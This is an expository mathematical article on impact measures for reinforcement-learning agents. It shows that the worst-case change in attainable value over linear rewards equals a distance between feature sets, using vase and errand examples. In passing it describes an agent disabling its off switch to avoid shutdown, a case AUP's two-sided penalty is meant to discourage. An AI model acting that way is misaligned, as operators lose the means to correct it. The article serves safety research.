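# Worst-case change in attainable value over all rewards linear in given features

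## Background: attainable value, linear rewards and measures of an agent's impact

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function and an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. An impact measure is a number for how much an agent's action changes its surroundings beyond what the task requires. Some impact measures are based on later goals, which the designer represents with other reward functions. For each of these functions, the designer compares how much reward the agent could still collect after the action with how much it could have collected otherwise. The worst-case change in attainable value is the largest such difference over an infinite class of reward functions, all weighted sums of a fixed list of features.

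*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a robot that has to get from one point to another quickly, with a vase on the shortest path. A small version with numbers illustrates the definitions. The robot starts at a door and its task is at a desk. The short route takes one step and breaks the vase. A detour through a corridor takes two steps and leaves the vase whole. The robot can also wait where it is, and once it reaches the desk it stays there.

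### Decision processes and occupancy measures

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A state records everything that bears on the future, so "at the desk, vase whole" and "at the desk, vase broken" are separate states. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its face value. The attainable value of a state s under r is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can earn from there:

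V_r(s) = max over π of E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

Q_r(s,a) stands for the same quantity when the agent must begin with action a and chooses freely afterwards.

Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for every step at the desk and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. By the short route, the robot is at the desk from step 1 on, and its return is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The detour gets it there one step later, for a return of 8.1. The designer's reward has no term for the vase, so the optimal policy takes the short route and breaks it.

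A policy's expected reward depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, write this count as

x(s′,a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · 1{s_t = s′, a_t = a} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the occupancy measure: the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s′, with a visit at time t adding γ^t to the count. The short route has an entry of 1 at the door and 9 at the desk with the vase broken. The detour has 1 at the door, 0.9 in the corridor and 8.1 at the desk with the vase whole. Both sets of entries sum to 10, because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Some authors, among them Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, multiply everything by 1 − γ so that the entries form a probability distribution.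 That rescales every value by the same factor and has no other effect.

An arbitrary list of nonnegative numbers need not be an occupancy measure, since a process can leave a state only as often as it enters. For a process that starts in s, the flow constraint at each state s′ is

Σ_a x(s′,a) = 1{s′ = s} + γ · Σ_{u,a} P(s′|u,a) · x(u,a).

The left side is the total count at s′. The right side is 1 if the process starts there, plus the discounted inflow. In the corridor, for instance, one unit of detour at the door produces an inflow of 0.9. These equations, together with x ≥ 0, are the only constraints. For any x that satisfies them, the policy that picks action a in state s′ with probability x(s′,a) / Σ_b x(s′,b) has x as its occupancy measure. (In states with a total count of zero, the policy can pick any action.) Expected reward is Σ r(s′,a) · x(s′,a), which is linear in x, so finding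 the attainable value means solving a linear program, that is, maximizing a linear function under linear constraints.

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the constraints are linear and the fixed total of 1/(1 − γ) keeps the region they define bounded. The region is therefore a convex polytope, the set of all weighted averages of finitely many corners. An average of two occupancy measures corresponds to the robot tossing a coin at the door and then following one policy or the other throughout. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, one that picks a single action in every state. Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, uses this correspondence for problems with a fixed number of steps, and it also holds in the discounted case.

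### Features and the feature set F(s)

Let φ(s,a) be a vector of d features that the designer considers relevant. The linear reward class contains every reward of the form w·φ(s,a), where the weight vector w lies in some bounded set W. Yang takes W to be the box in which each weight lies between −1 and 1. W must be bounded because doubling w doubles every value, so without a limit the largest change would be either zero or infinite.

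For the robot, let the first feature be 1 at the desk and the second be 1 while the vase is whole. The designer's reward then has weights (1, 0). The feature expectation of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the feature vectors along its path, or equivalently Σ φ(s′,a) · x(s′,a).

| Policy from the door | Discounted time at the desk | Discounted time with the vase whole |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 9 | 1 |
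| Detour | 8.1 | 10 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 10 |

The feature set F(s) contains all feature expectations that policies can achieve from s. For the door, it is the triangle with these three points as corners. A policy that waits for a few steps and then takes the short route has feature expectations on the side between the first and third points, and choosing between policies at random gives the rest of the triangle.

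F(s) is always a polytope because each feature total is a fixed linear function of x, which makes F(s) the image of the occupancy polytope under a linear map. A linear map sends a weighted average of points to the same weighted average of their images, so the image of a polytope consists of all the weighted averages of the images of its corners. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* for the objective values of policies that respect safety limits, and note that convexity depends on allowing randomized policies. With only deterministic policies, the triangle could be reduced to separate points. This restriction makes no difference for linear rewards, since a linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner.

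It follows that the attainable value under weights w is

V_w(s) = max { w·y : y ∈ F(s) }.

In convex geometry, the right-hand side is called the support function of F(s), which gives the largest value of w·y over all points y in F(s). At weights (1, 0), the robot's best corner is the short route. Once the weight on the vase exceeds 0.1, the detour is better.

Many corners of the occupancy polytope do not map to corners of F(s). In an example of Yang's, a freight terminal scores its plans on two criteria and can achieve the totals (0,0), (2,0), (0,2), (2,2) and (1,2). The first four are the corners of a square, and the last lies on one of its edges. No choice of weights makes the last total strictly the best, so attainable value under linear rewards depends only on the square.

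A related object stores feature expectations for one policy at a time. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, define the successor features ψ^π(s,a) as the expected discounted sum of features when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. The value of that policy is then ψ^π(s,a)·w for any weights w. Successor features satisfy the recursion

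ψ^π(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ · E[ ψ^π(s′,π(s′)) ],

with π(s′) the action that π picks in the next state s′. An algorithm that learns values can therefore learn them, with features in place of rewards. When the weights change and the environment does not, nobody has to learn ψ again. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a producer whose production line is stable while the prices of the goods vary. But one ψ describes one policy, and so gives a single point of F(s). Describing the whole set takes many policies.

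Barreto and colleagues observe that requiring rewards to be linear in the features rules out no reward function if the designer can choose the features freely, since any reward can itself be a feature. A designer could also give every state-action pair its own indicator feature, which makes every reward function linear and F(s) the occupancy polytope. Linearity does rule out some reward functions when the list of features is short and fixed before anyone knows the correct reward.

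### Why designers measure impact

Reward functions are hard to write. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) still describes imperfect reward signals as a core challenge for the field, with agents scoring highly on the stated reward through behavior the designer did not intend. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) attributes much of this difficulty to the fact that designers can usually say what completes the task but find it much harder to list everything in the environment that the agent should leave alone. An impact penalty is a coarse substitute for that list.

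Some mistakes in a reward do little harm, because the designer notices them and corrects the reward. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, treat reward design as a repeated game in which designers state a reward, the agent optimizes it, and the designers revise it. They are concerned with actions that make revision useless. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment because of a faulty reward, correcting the reward does not repair the equipment. Similarly, the designer of the robot at the desk can raise the weight on the vase from 0 to 0.2, which would have made the detour optimal, but once the vase is broken, no policy earns anything from the second feature.

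Forbidding all irreversible acts would be too strict, because some tasks require them. Krakovna and colleagues contrast breaking the vase with making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They subtract a penalty from the task reward and scale it to outweigh the small gain from a shorter path but not the large gain from finishing the omelette.

Any such penalty needs a baseline, the situation the designer compares an action's result with. The starting state, the obvious choice, works badly when the world changes by itself. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, because the customer would otherwise eat the sushi, which is irreversible.

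The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. This baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its task after completing it. Suppose the agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. In the baseline world the vase is broken, so the agent lowers its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues therefore introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is then penalized for an effect only once, at the step that causes it, and has no reason to undo a finished task.

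Each of these choices has a drawback. A one-step comparison can miss much of a delayed effect, such as when the agent sets a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later. Designers usually address this with a rollout, in which they simulate doing nothing from both situations for some time and compare the results. Lindner and colleagues add that inaction may be dangerous, as when the agent is driving a car on a highway. They also discuss cases where the agent should undo an effect. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it before the wind knocks something over, but the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to do so.

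### Attainable utility preservation and relative reachability

The method of Turner and colleagues, attainable utility preservation (AUP), starts from a finite list of auxiliary rewards R₁, …, R_N. Writing Q_i for the Q-function of R_i, the penalty for action a in state s is

Penalty(s,a) = Σ_i | Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s, no-op) |,

where "no-op" is the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximizes R(s,a) − λ · Penalty(s,a) / Scale(s). The scale is typically the sum of the Q_i(s, no-op), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

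In the vase scene, the two features can serve as the auxiliary rewards. After waiting one step, the robot can still obtain 8.1 from the desk or 10 from the vase. The short route changes these values to 9 and 1, so its penalty is 0.9 + 9 = 9.9. The first step of the detour leaves them at 8.1 and 10, so its penalty is zero.

A gain accounts for 0.9 of the 9.9, even though nobody minds if the robot becomes better at the correct task. Turner and colleagues use the example of shutdown to defend the absolute value, which penalizes gains as well as losses. An agent that expects its operators to switch it off could disable the switch, which raises its attainable value under nearly every reward. Penalizing only decreases would not discourage this, and the operators would lose their means of correcting the agent.

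Relative reachability, the earlier measure of Krakovna and colleagues, does count only decreases. They define the reachability R(x;y) of state y from state x as the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps until the agent first arrives at y. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states y,

(1/|S|) · Σ_y max( R(baseline;y) − R(current;y), 0 ),

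with |S| the number of states. It replaced a cruder measure, which asked only whether the agent could get back to the baseline state and so gave the same maximal penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

The reachability of a state y is the attainable value of a reward that is 1 on arriving at y and 0 otherwise, provided the agent cannot collect that reward twice in an episode. Krakovna and colleagues state this condition, without which the agent could stay in y and earn 1 at every step. Relative reachability is therefore the case of AUP that uses one such reward per state and ignores increases in value. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) write both measures as a weighted sum of value differences. The measures differ in their list of rewards and in the function applied to each difference.

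### From a list of rewards to a whole class

Turner and colleagues do not assume that the correct reward is on the auxiliary list. They argue that attainable values under different rewards tend to rise and fall together, so preserving many of them probably preserves the attainable value of the correct reward. Their experiments with random lists support this in small environments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists limitations of AUP, including its lack of formal guarantees on how often the agent violates a safety target and its lack of a principled way to choose λ.

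A list of auxiliary rewards can miss a loss of attainable value. Suppose the robot could have both watered the plants and fetched the mail, but an action drains its battery, leaving enough charge for either errand but not both. Ignoring discounting, the attainable value under a reward of 1 for watering is 1 before and after the action, and the same is true for the mail, so the AUP penalty with these two auxiliary rewards is zero. Yet under the sum of the two rewards, the attainable value drops from 2 to 1. More samples would help, but a list drawn at random can still miss a reward under which the change is large. A list fitted to the environment can do better. Yang studies a planner that keeps only some of its possible first actions, and proves that a finite list of weights, at most one for each corner of the full feature set, is enough to tell whether the restriction lowers attainable value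 under any linear reward. The proof builds the list from the corners themselves, and the list shows whether there is a loss but not how large it can be.

This raises the question of whether one can bound the change for every reward in an infinite class at once. For the linear reward class, the quantity to bound is the worst-case change,

max over w in W of | Q_w(s,a) − Q_w(s, no-op) |,

where Q_w is the Q-function of the reward w·φ. The worst-case loss is the corresponding maximum over falls in value alone. With the two errands as features and weights between −1 and 1, the weights (1, 1) are in the class, and the maximum therefore includes the loss that the list missed. Although it runs over infinitely many weights, the worst-case change equals a distance between two feature sets, and that is what makes it a quantity one can hope to compute.

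This approach assumes that the correct reward is linear in the given features, an assumption Turner and colleagues declined to make. They note that a competing method assumes linearity in state features while theirs does not, and they doubt that designers can write down a reasonable set of candidate rewards in advance. Liu and colleagues, working on a different worst-case problem, adopt the linear assumption in one version of their algorithm, partly because a person can then see from the weights which features the worst reward depends on. The assumption matters for impact measures because a bound over the linear class covers the correct reward only if that reward belongs to the class. In the scene with the vase, no feature records the state of the floor, so a robot that scratched the floor while it waited would produce a worst-case change of zero.

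## Proof that the worst-case change is a distance between feature sets

The robot with the drained battery can still water the plants or fetch the mail, but not both. With one feature per errand and no discounting, its feature set is a square with corners (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) without the action, and a triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) with it. The only corner lost is (1,1), and its distance from the triangle equals the worst-case loss in attainable value. The same relation holds for any two feature sets, as long as the distance measure matches the allowed weights.

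In the proof, F is the feature set when the agent does nothing for one step, and G is the feature set when it takes the action. Both sets are convex, closed and bounded.

### Attainable value as a support function

A policy with feature expectation y earns w·y under the reward w·φ, because expectations and sums are linear. Attainable value is therefore the support function of the feature set,

V_w(s) = h_{F(s)}(w),

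where h_K(w) stands for the largest value of w·y over a set K.

*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) uses this identity for planning. For a new reward, maximizing over the computed set gives the optimal value, and the maximizing point gives an optimal first action. In one of the paper's examples, a 3×3 gridworld with two features, the set for one state has five corners. Each corner belongs to a policy that is optimal for some reward, and the policy "always go down" is optimal for the weights (−1,−1).

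If w has length 1, h_K(w) is how far K extends in the direction w. The loss under w is therefore how much farther F extends than G in that direction, and the worst-case loss is the largest such amount over all allowed weights.

### The minimax formula

Let W be a convex, closed and bounded set of weights. The worst-case loss from F to G is

L_W(F→G) = max over w in W of [ h_F(w) − h_G(w) ].

The formula to prove is

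L_W(F→G) = max over x in F, min over y in G, of h_W(x − y),

where h_W(z) is the support function of the weight set itself, the largest value of w·z over w in W. The left side compares two optimal values for each of infinitely many rewards. The right side compares points, and the rewards enter only through h_W.

The first step is to write out the two support functions. Subtracting a maximum over y is the same as adding a minimum of the negative, so

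h_F(w) − h_G(w) = max over x in F, min over y in G, of w·(x − y).

The worst-case loss is the maximum of this expression over w. Two maxima can change places freely, which gives

L_W(F→G) = max over x, max over w, min over y, of w·(x − y).

The next step exchanges the maximum over w with the minimum over y, which requires the minimax theorem. For any function, a maximum of minima is at most the corresponding minimum of maxima. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two are equal for mixed strategies in zero-sum games, and later versions cover any function that is linear in each argument on convex, closed and bounded sets. With x fixed, w·(x − y) is linear in w for fixed y and linear in y, up to a constant, for fixed w. Both W and G are convex, so the exchange is valid. The inner maximum over w is h_W(x − y) by definition, which completes the proof.

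After the exchange, the agent must choose one y that works for every w, rather than choosing y after learning w. So if the worst-case loss is L, then for each policy available without the action, there is a single policy available after the action that does at most L worse under every reward in the class.

The two errands show why this requires randomized policies. Suppose W contains all weight vectors of length at most 1. If the robot knows the weights, it does the more valuable errand, and its largest loss is 1/√2, or about 0.71, when both errands have equal weight. If it has to commit to watering the plants before it knows the weights, it can lose 1, since all the weight may be on the mail. But it can toss a fair coin, which gives it the feature expectation (½,½). The difference from (1,1) is (½,½), whose length is again about 0.71. Without randomized policies, G would consist of separate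 points and the two sides of the formula would differ.

The maximum over x can be found by checking only the corners of F, because the distance from x to a convex set is a convex function of x, and a convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. In the errand example, (1,1) is the only corner of the square outside the triangle, so it determines the loss.

### Weight sets and the distances they produce

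The value h_W(z) is the largest w·z over the weights w in W. If W is the box [−1,1]^d, the best w has +1 wherever z is positive and −1 wherever it is negative, so h_W(z) is the sum of the absolute values |z_i|, which is the ℓ1 norm of z. If W is the ℓ2 ball, which contains the weights of Euclidean length at most 1, the best w is the unit vector in the direction of z, and h_W(z) is the Euclidean length of z. If W is the ℓ1 ball, which contains the weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the best w puts all its weight on the coordinate of z with the largest absolute value.

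| Allowed weights | h_W(x − y) | Loss in the errand example |
|---|---|---|
| Box [−1,1]^d | Sum of absolute differences (ℓ1 distance) | 1 |
| Euclidean length at most 1 | Euclidean distance | 0.71 |
| Absolute values sum to at most 1 | Largest absolute difference in one coordinate | 0.5 |
| Box [0,1]^d | Sum of shortfalls, Σ max(x_i − y_i, 0) | 1 |
| Nonnegative, sum exactly 1 | Largest signed difference x_i − y_i | 0.5 |

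Other papers use these distances to compare two single policies. Hidajat (2026), in *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces*, notes that the distance between two occupancy measures equals the largest difference in value between the policies that an adversary with bounded rewards can create. Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Point Imitation Learning*, compare a learner with an expert whose cost function is unknown. When the cost weights have Euclidean length at most 1, their measure is the Euclidean distance between the feature expectations. When the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, it is the learner's largest excess cost on any one feature. In both papers each set is a single point, so the proof needs no minimax theorem. An impact measure requires one because the agent can re-optimize after the action, which makes the comparison one between sets.

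The choice of W reflects what the designer believes about the correct reward. When W is the box, a change that affects ten features can count ten times as much as a change that affects one. When the weights instead share a fixed total, the loss cannot exceed the largest difference in a single feature.

Nonnegative weights suit a designer who is sure that more of each feature is never bad. Suppose an action starts a noisy machine that the robot cannot stop. Without the action, the robot could keep the discounted total of noise anywhere between 0 and 10, but with the action the total is always 10. If the noise weight can be negative, the worst-case loss is 10, because the class includes a reward that penalizes noise. If the weight must lie between 0 and 1, the loss is zero, because the robot can still make at least as much noise as before. A designer who wrongly assumed that noise is never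 bad would therefore miss this loss.

### Which reward attains the maximum

A witness reward is a weight vector under which the loss is at least a stated amount. For Euclidean distance, if x is the corner of F furthest from G, and y is the point of G nearest to x, then (x − y)/‖x − y‖ is a witness for the full worst-case loss. In the errand example, this witness puts equal weights on plants and mail. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) gives the same expression for the cost that best separates a policy from an expert.

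The box needs more care because a plan can be much closer to a mixture of other plans than to any one of them. In one of Yang's examples, three plans have totals (0,0), (2,4) and (1,3), and the planner keeps only the first two. The third plan's ℓ1 distances from those two are 4 and 2, but its distance from the line segment between them is only ½. The nearest point on the segment is (1.5, 3), which results from following the second plan with probability ¾ and the first with probability ¼.

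The difference between the third plan and this mixture is (−½, 0), so the first weight of a witness must be −1. The second weight does not affect the comparison between the third plan and the mixture, because the second coordinate of the difference is zero. But the planner can also use either of its plans without mixing, which limits the choice of second weight. With weights (−1, 1), the second and third plans both score 2, so there is no loss. Only (−1, ½) gives the full loss, because both retained plans score 0 and the third scores ½.

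The retained plans tie because the nearest point y is also the best point in G under the witness reward, and an average of several points can be best only if all of them are equally good. The witness reward in the errand example makes the robot indifferent between the plants and the mail for the same reason. A search for the reward under which an action does the most harm should therefore include rewards under which the agent's remaining options tie.

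### Losses, gains and the Hausdorff distance

Yang proves the loss formula for weights in [−1,1]^d, in the setting where a planner keeps a menu of first actions and plans freely afterwards. Writing P for the feature set with all first actions and P_M for the set with the menu M, the result is

L(M) = max over corners u of P of dist₁(u, P_M),

where dist₁ is the ℓ1 distance from a point to the nearest point of a set. This is the directed distance from P to P_M, which measures how far P reaches outside P_M and ignores anything P_M might contain beyond P.

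Yang proves this by enlarging P_M, without mentioning the minimax theorem. Adding every vector of ℓ1 length at most δ to every point of P_M raises its support function at w by δ times the largest |w_i|. The worst-case loss is at most δ exactly when the enlarged set's support function is at least that of P in every direction, which happens exactly when the enlarged set contains P. The smallest such δ is therefore both the worst-case loss and the directed distance.

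A menu can only remove options, so P_M always lies inside P. An action in an impact problem can remove some options and add others, so neither feature set need contain the other. Yang's proof doesn't use the inclusion, so it also works in this case unchanged. Yang assumes a finite number of steps, but the proof needs only closed, bounded and convex sets, so it applies to discounted problems too.

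The worst-case change includes gains. For each w, the absolute difference |h_F(w) − h_G(w)| is the larger of h_F(w) − h_G(w) and h_G(w) − h_F(w), and so

worst-case change = max { L_W(F→G), L_W(G→F) }.

When W is the unit ball of a norm, the right side is the Hausdorff distance between F and G: the smallest ρ such that every point of each set lies within ρ of the other set. König (2018), in *Computational Aspects of the Hausdorff Distance in Unbounded Dimension*, proves this as Lemma 2.4, for any norm and any two closed, bounded, convex sets:

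δ(F,G) = max over u in B° of | h_F(u) − h_G(u) |.

Here B is the unit ball of the norm that measures distances, and B° is its polar, the set of all u with u·x ≤ 1 for every x in B. B° is also the set W of reward weights. If B is the ℓ1 ball, B° is the box [−1,1]^d, as in the first row of the table.

König first shows that attainable value changes by at most ρ for every reward in the class. If F lies within ρ of G, then h_F(u) exceeds h_G(u) by at most ρ for any u in B°, and the same is true with F and G exchanged. To show that some reward reaches this bound, König takes a point of one set whose distance from the other set is exactly ρ, finds the nearest point in the other set, and uses the two points to construct a direction in which the support functions differ by ρ.

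The triangle in the errand example lies inside the square, so the reverse loss is zero and the worst-case change equals the loss. The opposite happens if disabling an off switch gives the agent new possibilities and removes none. F then lies inside G, so the worst-case loss is zero but the worst-case change is positive, and only the two-sided distance discourages the action.

### Zero loss and the conditions on the weights

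If W is a norm ball, the worst-case loss is zero exactly when F lies inside G. If F lies inside G, there is no loss, because a maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. Conversely, suppose F contains a point x outside G. Because G is closed and convex, a hyperplane separates x from G, so some w satisfies w·x > h_G(w). Dividing w by a large enough positive number brings it into W and preserves the inequality, so attainable value falls under that reward. Yang uses this argument to show that a menu is lossless exactly when each corner of the full feature set can still be achieved by at least one action on the menu.

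The two-sided change is zero only if F and G are equal.

With weights in [0,1]^d, the condition for zero loss is weaker. For each x in F, G must contain some y that is at least as large in every coordinate, but G need not contain x itself. The noisy machine meets this condition because its totals are between 0 and 10 before the action and exactly 10 after it.

Without a bound on the weights, the loss would be zero if F lies inside G and infinite otherwise. Doubling all the weight limits doubles the loss. Recording a feature in seconds instead of minutes multiplies its contribution to the ℓ1 distance by 60, unless the designer reduces the limit on its weight by the same factor. Losses computed with different weight sets or units are therefore not comparable.

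If W is not convex, the exchange of maximum and minimum can fail, and the formula then gives only an upper bound on the loss. In the errand example, suppose W contains only four rewards, each with a weight of 1 or −1 on one errand and 0 on the other. No value changes under any of them, so the true loss is zero. But these rewards are the corners of the ℓ1 ball, where the maximum defining h_W is always attained, so h_W is still the largest absolute coordinate and the formula gives 0.5. That is the loss under the weights (½,½), which are the average of two of the four rewards but are not in W.

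A finite list of auxiliary rewards, as in attainable utility preservation (AUP), has the same limitation. If the list contains each feature with weights 1 and −1, the attainable values give the largest and smallest achievable total for each feature. These totals determine the smallest box around the feature set, which is the same for the square and the triangle. If the set shrinks but its box stays the same, the attainable values of the listed rewards don't change.

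Using all the corners of [−1,1]^d does not solve the problem either. In another of Yang's examples, the possible totals are (0,0), (0,4) and (1,2), and the planner keeps the first two. One of the retained outcomes is optimal at each of the four corners of the weight box, so the loss is zero at all of them. But under the weights (1,0), the discarded outcome scores 1 and the others score 0. The ℓ1 distance from (1,2) to the segment between the retained outcomes is also 1, which is correct for the full box but an overestimate for its four corners alone. König explains that this happens because the difference between two support functions is not always convex, so its maximum over W can lie away from the corners.

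### Feature sets for a single action

An impact penalty compares actions, so it needs the feature expectations that are achievable when the agent has to begin with a particular action a. This set is

F(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ · Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) · F(s′).

The sum is a Minkowski sum, the set of all sums that take one point from each set. It takes this form because the agent sees the next state before choosing what to do there, so it can pick a point from each F(s′) separately. Each choice gives a probability-weighted average of these points, which is multiplied by the discount factor and added to the features of the first step.

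To check that this set gives the right values, one takes the support function of both sides. The largest value of w·(x + y) with x and y chosen separately is the sum of the two largest values, so support functions turn Minkowski sums into ordinary sums. Hence

h_{F(s,a)}(w) = w·φ(s,a) + γ · Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) · V_w(s′) = Q_w(s,a).

The last equality is the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The worst-case change from action a is therefore the distance between F(s,a) and F(s,no-op), and all the earlier results apply to these two sets.

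Brantley and colleagues construct action sets in this way, including for problems where the agent sees only part of the state. In their gridworld, moving up from the bottom-left square always leads to the square above it, so the set for that action is a shifted and shrunken copy of the set for the upper square. The full set F(s) consists of all averages of points from the sets F(s,a). Repeating the construction from state to state is a way to compute all the sets.

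The formula also separates an action's immediate effect from its lasting effect. If waiting and acting lead to states with the same feature set, the two action sets differ only by a shift, and the distance between them is the norm of φ(s,a) − φ(s,no-op). An action can therefore have a positive worst-case change even if it has no effect beyond its first step. If instead the first-step features are equal and both actions have deterministic outcomes, the change is γ times the distance between the feature sets of the two next states.

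When outcomes are uncertain, the change is proportional to the risk. Suppose waiting leads to state u, while the action leads to u with probability 1 − p and to a damaged state v with probability p. With equal first-step features, the difference in support functions is

h_{F(s,a)}(w) − h_{F(s,no-op)}(w) = γ·p·[ h_{F(v)}(w) − h_{F(u)}(w) ],

and so the worst-case change is exactly γ·p times the distance between F(u) and F(v). A 1 percent risk of damage counts for 1 percent of what certain damage would. The "worst case" is thus a worst case over rewards only, and the measure still averages over chance. A designer who wants extra caution about rare disasters has to add it separately.

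### Published results and the remaining gap

The main components of this argument are published, but in separate fields. Brantley and colleagues present the feature sets and the support-function identity. They also use the Hausdorff distance between such sets to prove that their algorithm converges, by showing that each round of computation shrinks the distance between two candidate sets by at least a factor γ. They do not compare the sets before and after an action. König proves the two-sided identity in pure geometry, with no decision process, and Yang proves the one-sided version for menus. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) also uses a one-sided Hausdorff distance, but between sets of reward functions that could explain observed behavior. The formula for a general convex W, and its application to an action and a no-op,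 combine these results with the minimax theorem and require no new mathematical idea.

In work on power and side effects, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses similar definitions. It writes F(s) for the set of discounted state-visit counts that deterministic policies can produce, and attainable value as a maximum over this set. It measures an agent's power by averaging over a distribution of rewards, whereas the worst-case change takes the maximum over rewards. The average and the worst case can differ considerably. If the weights on the two errands are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the battery reduces the robot's attainable value only when both weights are positive, which happens a quarter of the time. The loss in those cases is the smaller weight, which averages ⅓. The average loss over all weights is therefore 1/12, while the worst-case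 loss is 1.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) does contain a bound over a whole class of rewards. Suppose that an agent in state s can reach s′ with certainty in k₁ steps, and can get from s′ to s with certainty in k₂ steps. Then for every reward that depends only on the state and lies between 0 and 1, the attainable values of s and s′ differ by at most

(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), where k is the larger of k₁ and k₂.

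With γ = 0.9 and two steps each way, the bound is 1.9, while the largest possible value of any state is 10.

The minimax formula gives another proof of this bound. Let each state have its own indicator feature and let W be the box [0,1]^d, so that only shortfalls count. Take any policy from s′, with visit counts x. From s, the agent can travel to s′ in k₁ steps and then follow the same policy, so its visit counts are at least γ^{k₁}·x. Its shortfall is at most (1 − γ^{k₁})·x, and since the entries of x sum to 1/(1 − γ), the total shortfall is at most (1 − γ^{k₁})/(1 − γ). The same argument in the other direction gives this bound with k₂ in place of k₁. The published bound depends only on travel times, whereas the set distance is the exact maximum and can be much smaller, for instance when two states lead to nearly the same options.

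Recent work on AUP, such as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, still uses finite lists of rewards, which amounts to comparing the two support functions at sampled points. Several literature searches found no paper that trains an agent with the distance between feature sets as its penalty, though the searches were not exhaustive. The known evidence for using the distance this way is therefore mathematical rather than experimental.

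## Worked calculations: a broken vase and a reversible detour

A robot works at a desk in a room with a vase of flowers. At each step it can work, tend the flowers, or idle, with feature vectors (1,0), (0,1), and (0,0) respectively. If it knocks the vase over now, it opens a shortcut to a supply cupboard, so every later step of work counts 1.2 instead of 1, but the flowers are gone for good. This version of the vase scene is simple enough to compute every attainable value by hand and compare the permanent damage with a disruption that the robot can undo.

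### The two feature sets

The values below are multiplied by 1 − γ, so a policy's normalized value is a weighted average of its per-step rewards. It approaches the plain average as γ approaches 1, as *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) points out. Turner and colleagues normalize values in their definition of power for a similar reason, since values without this factor tend to grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

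With the vase intact, the feature expectation of any policy is a weighted average of (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), and the robot can obtain each of these by repeating one action forever. The feature set F is therefore the right triangle with these three corners, where the horizontal axis is work and the vertical axis is flowers. Once the vase is broken, the feature set G is the line segment on the work axis from (0,0) to (1.2,0). It contains the bottom side of the triangle and extends 0.2 beyond the right-hand corner.

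The attainable values under weights w = (w₁,w₂) are

h_F(w) = max(w₁, w₂, 0) and h_G(w) = max(1.2·w₁, 0).

| Weights (work, flowers) | Value, vase intact | Value, vase broken | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| (5/6, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For weights in the box [−1,1]², the minimax formula reduces the search over all rewards to computing ℓ1 distances from corners. The only corner of F outside G is (0,1), and the nearest point of G is the origin, at distance 1. The worst-case loss is therefore 1, attained by the reward with weights (0,1), which counts only the flowers. The end of the segment at (1.2,0) is 0.2 away from the triangle's nearest point, (1,0), so the worst-case gain is 0.2. The two-sided change is the larger of the loss and the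 gain, which is 1.

The average over rewards is much smaller. Suppose both weights are independent and uniform on [−1,1]. When both are negative, idling is optimal and nothing changes. When only the flower weight is positive, the change is w₂, which averages 0.5. When only the work weight is positive, it is 0.2·w₁, which averages 0.1. When both are positive, the absolute change is |max(w₁,w₂) − 1.2·w₁|, and integrating it over the unit square gives 0.211. The four cases are equally likely, so the mean absolute change is

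(0 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.211)/4 ≈ 0.20,

or about a fifth of the worst case, a ratio that depends on the number of features.

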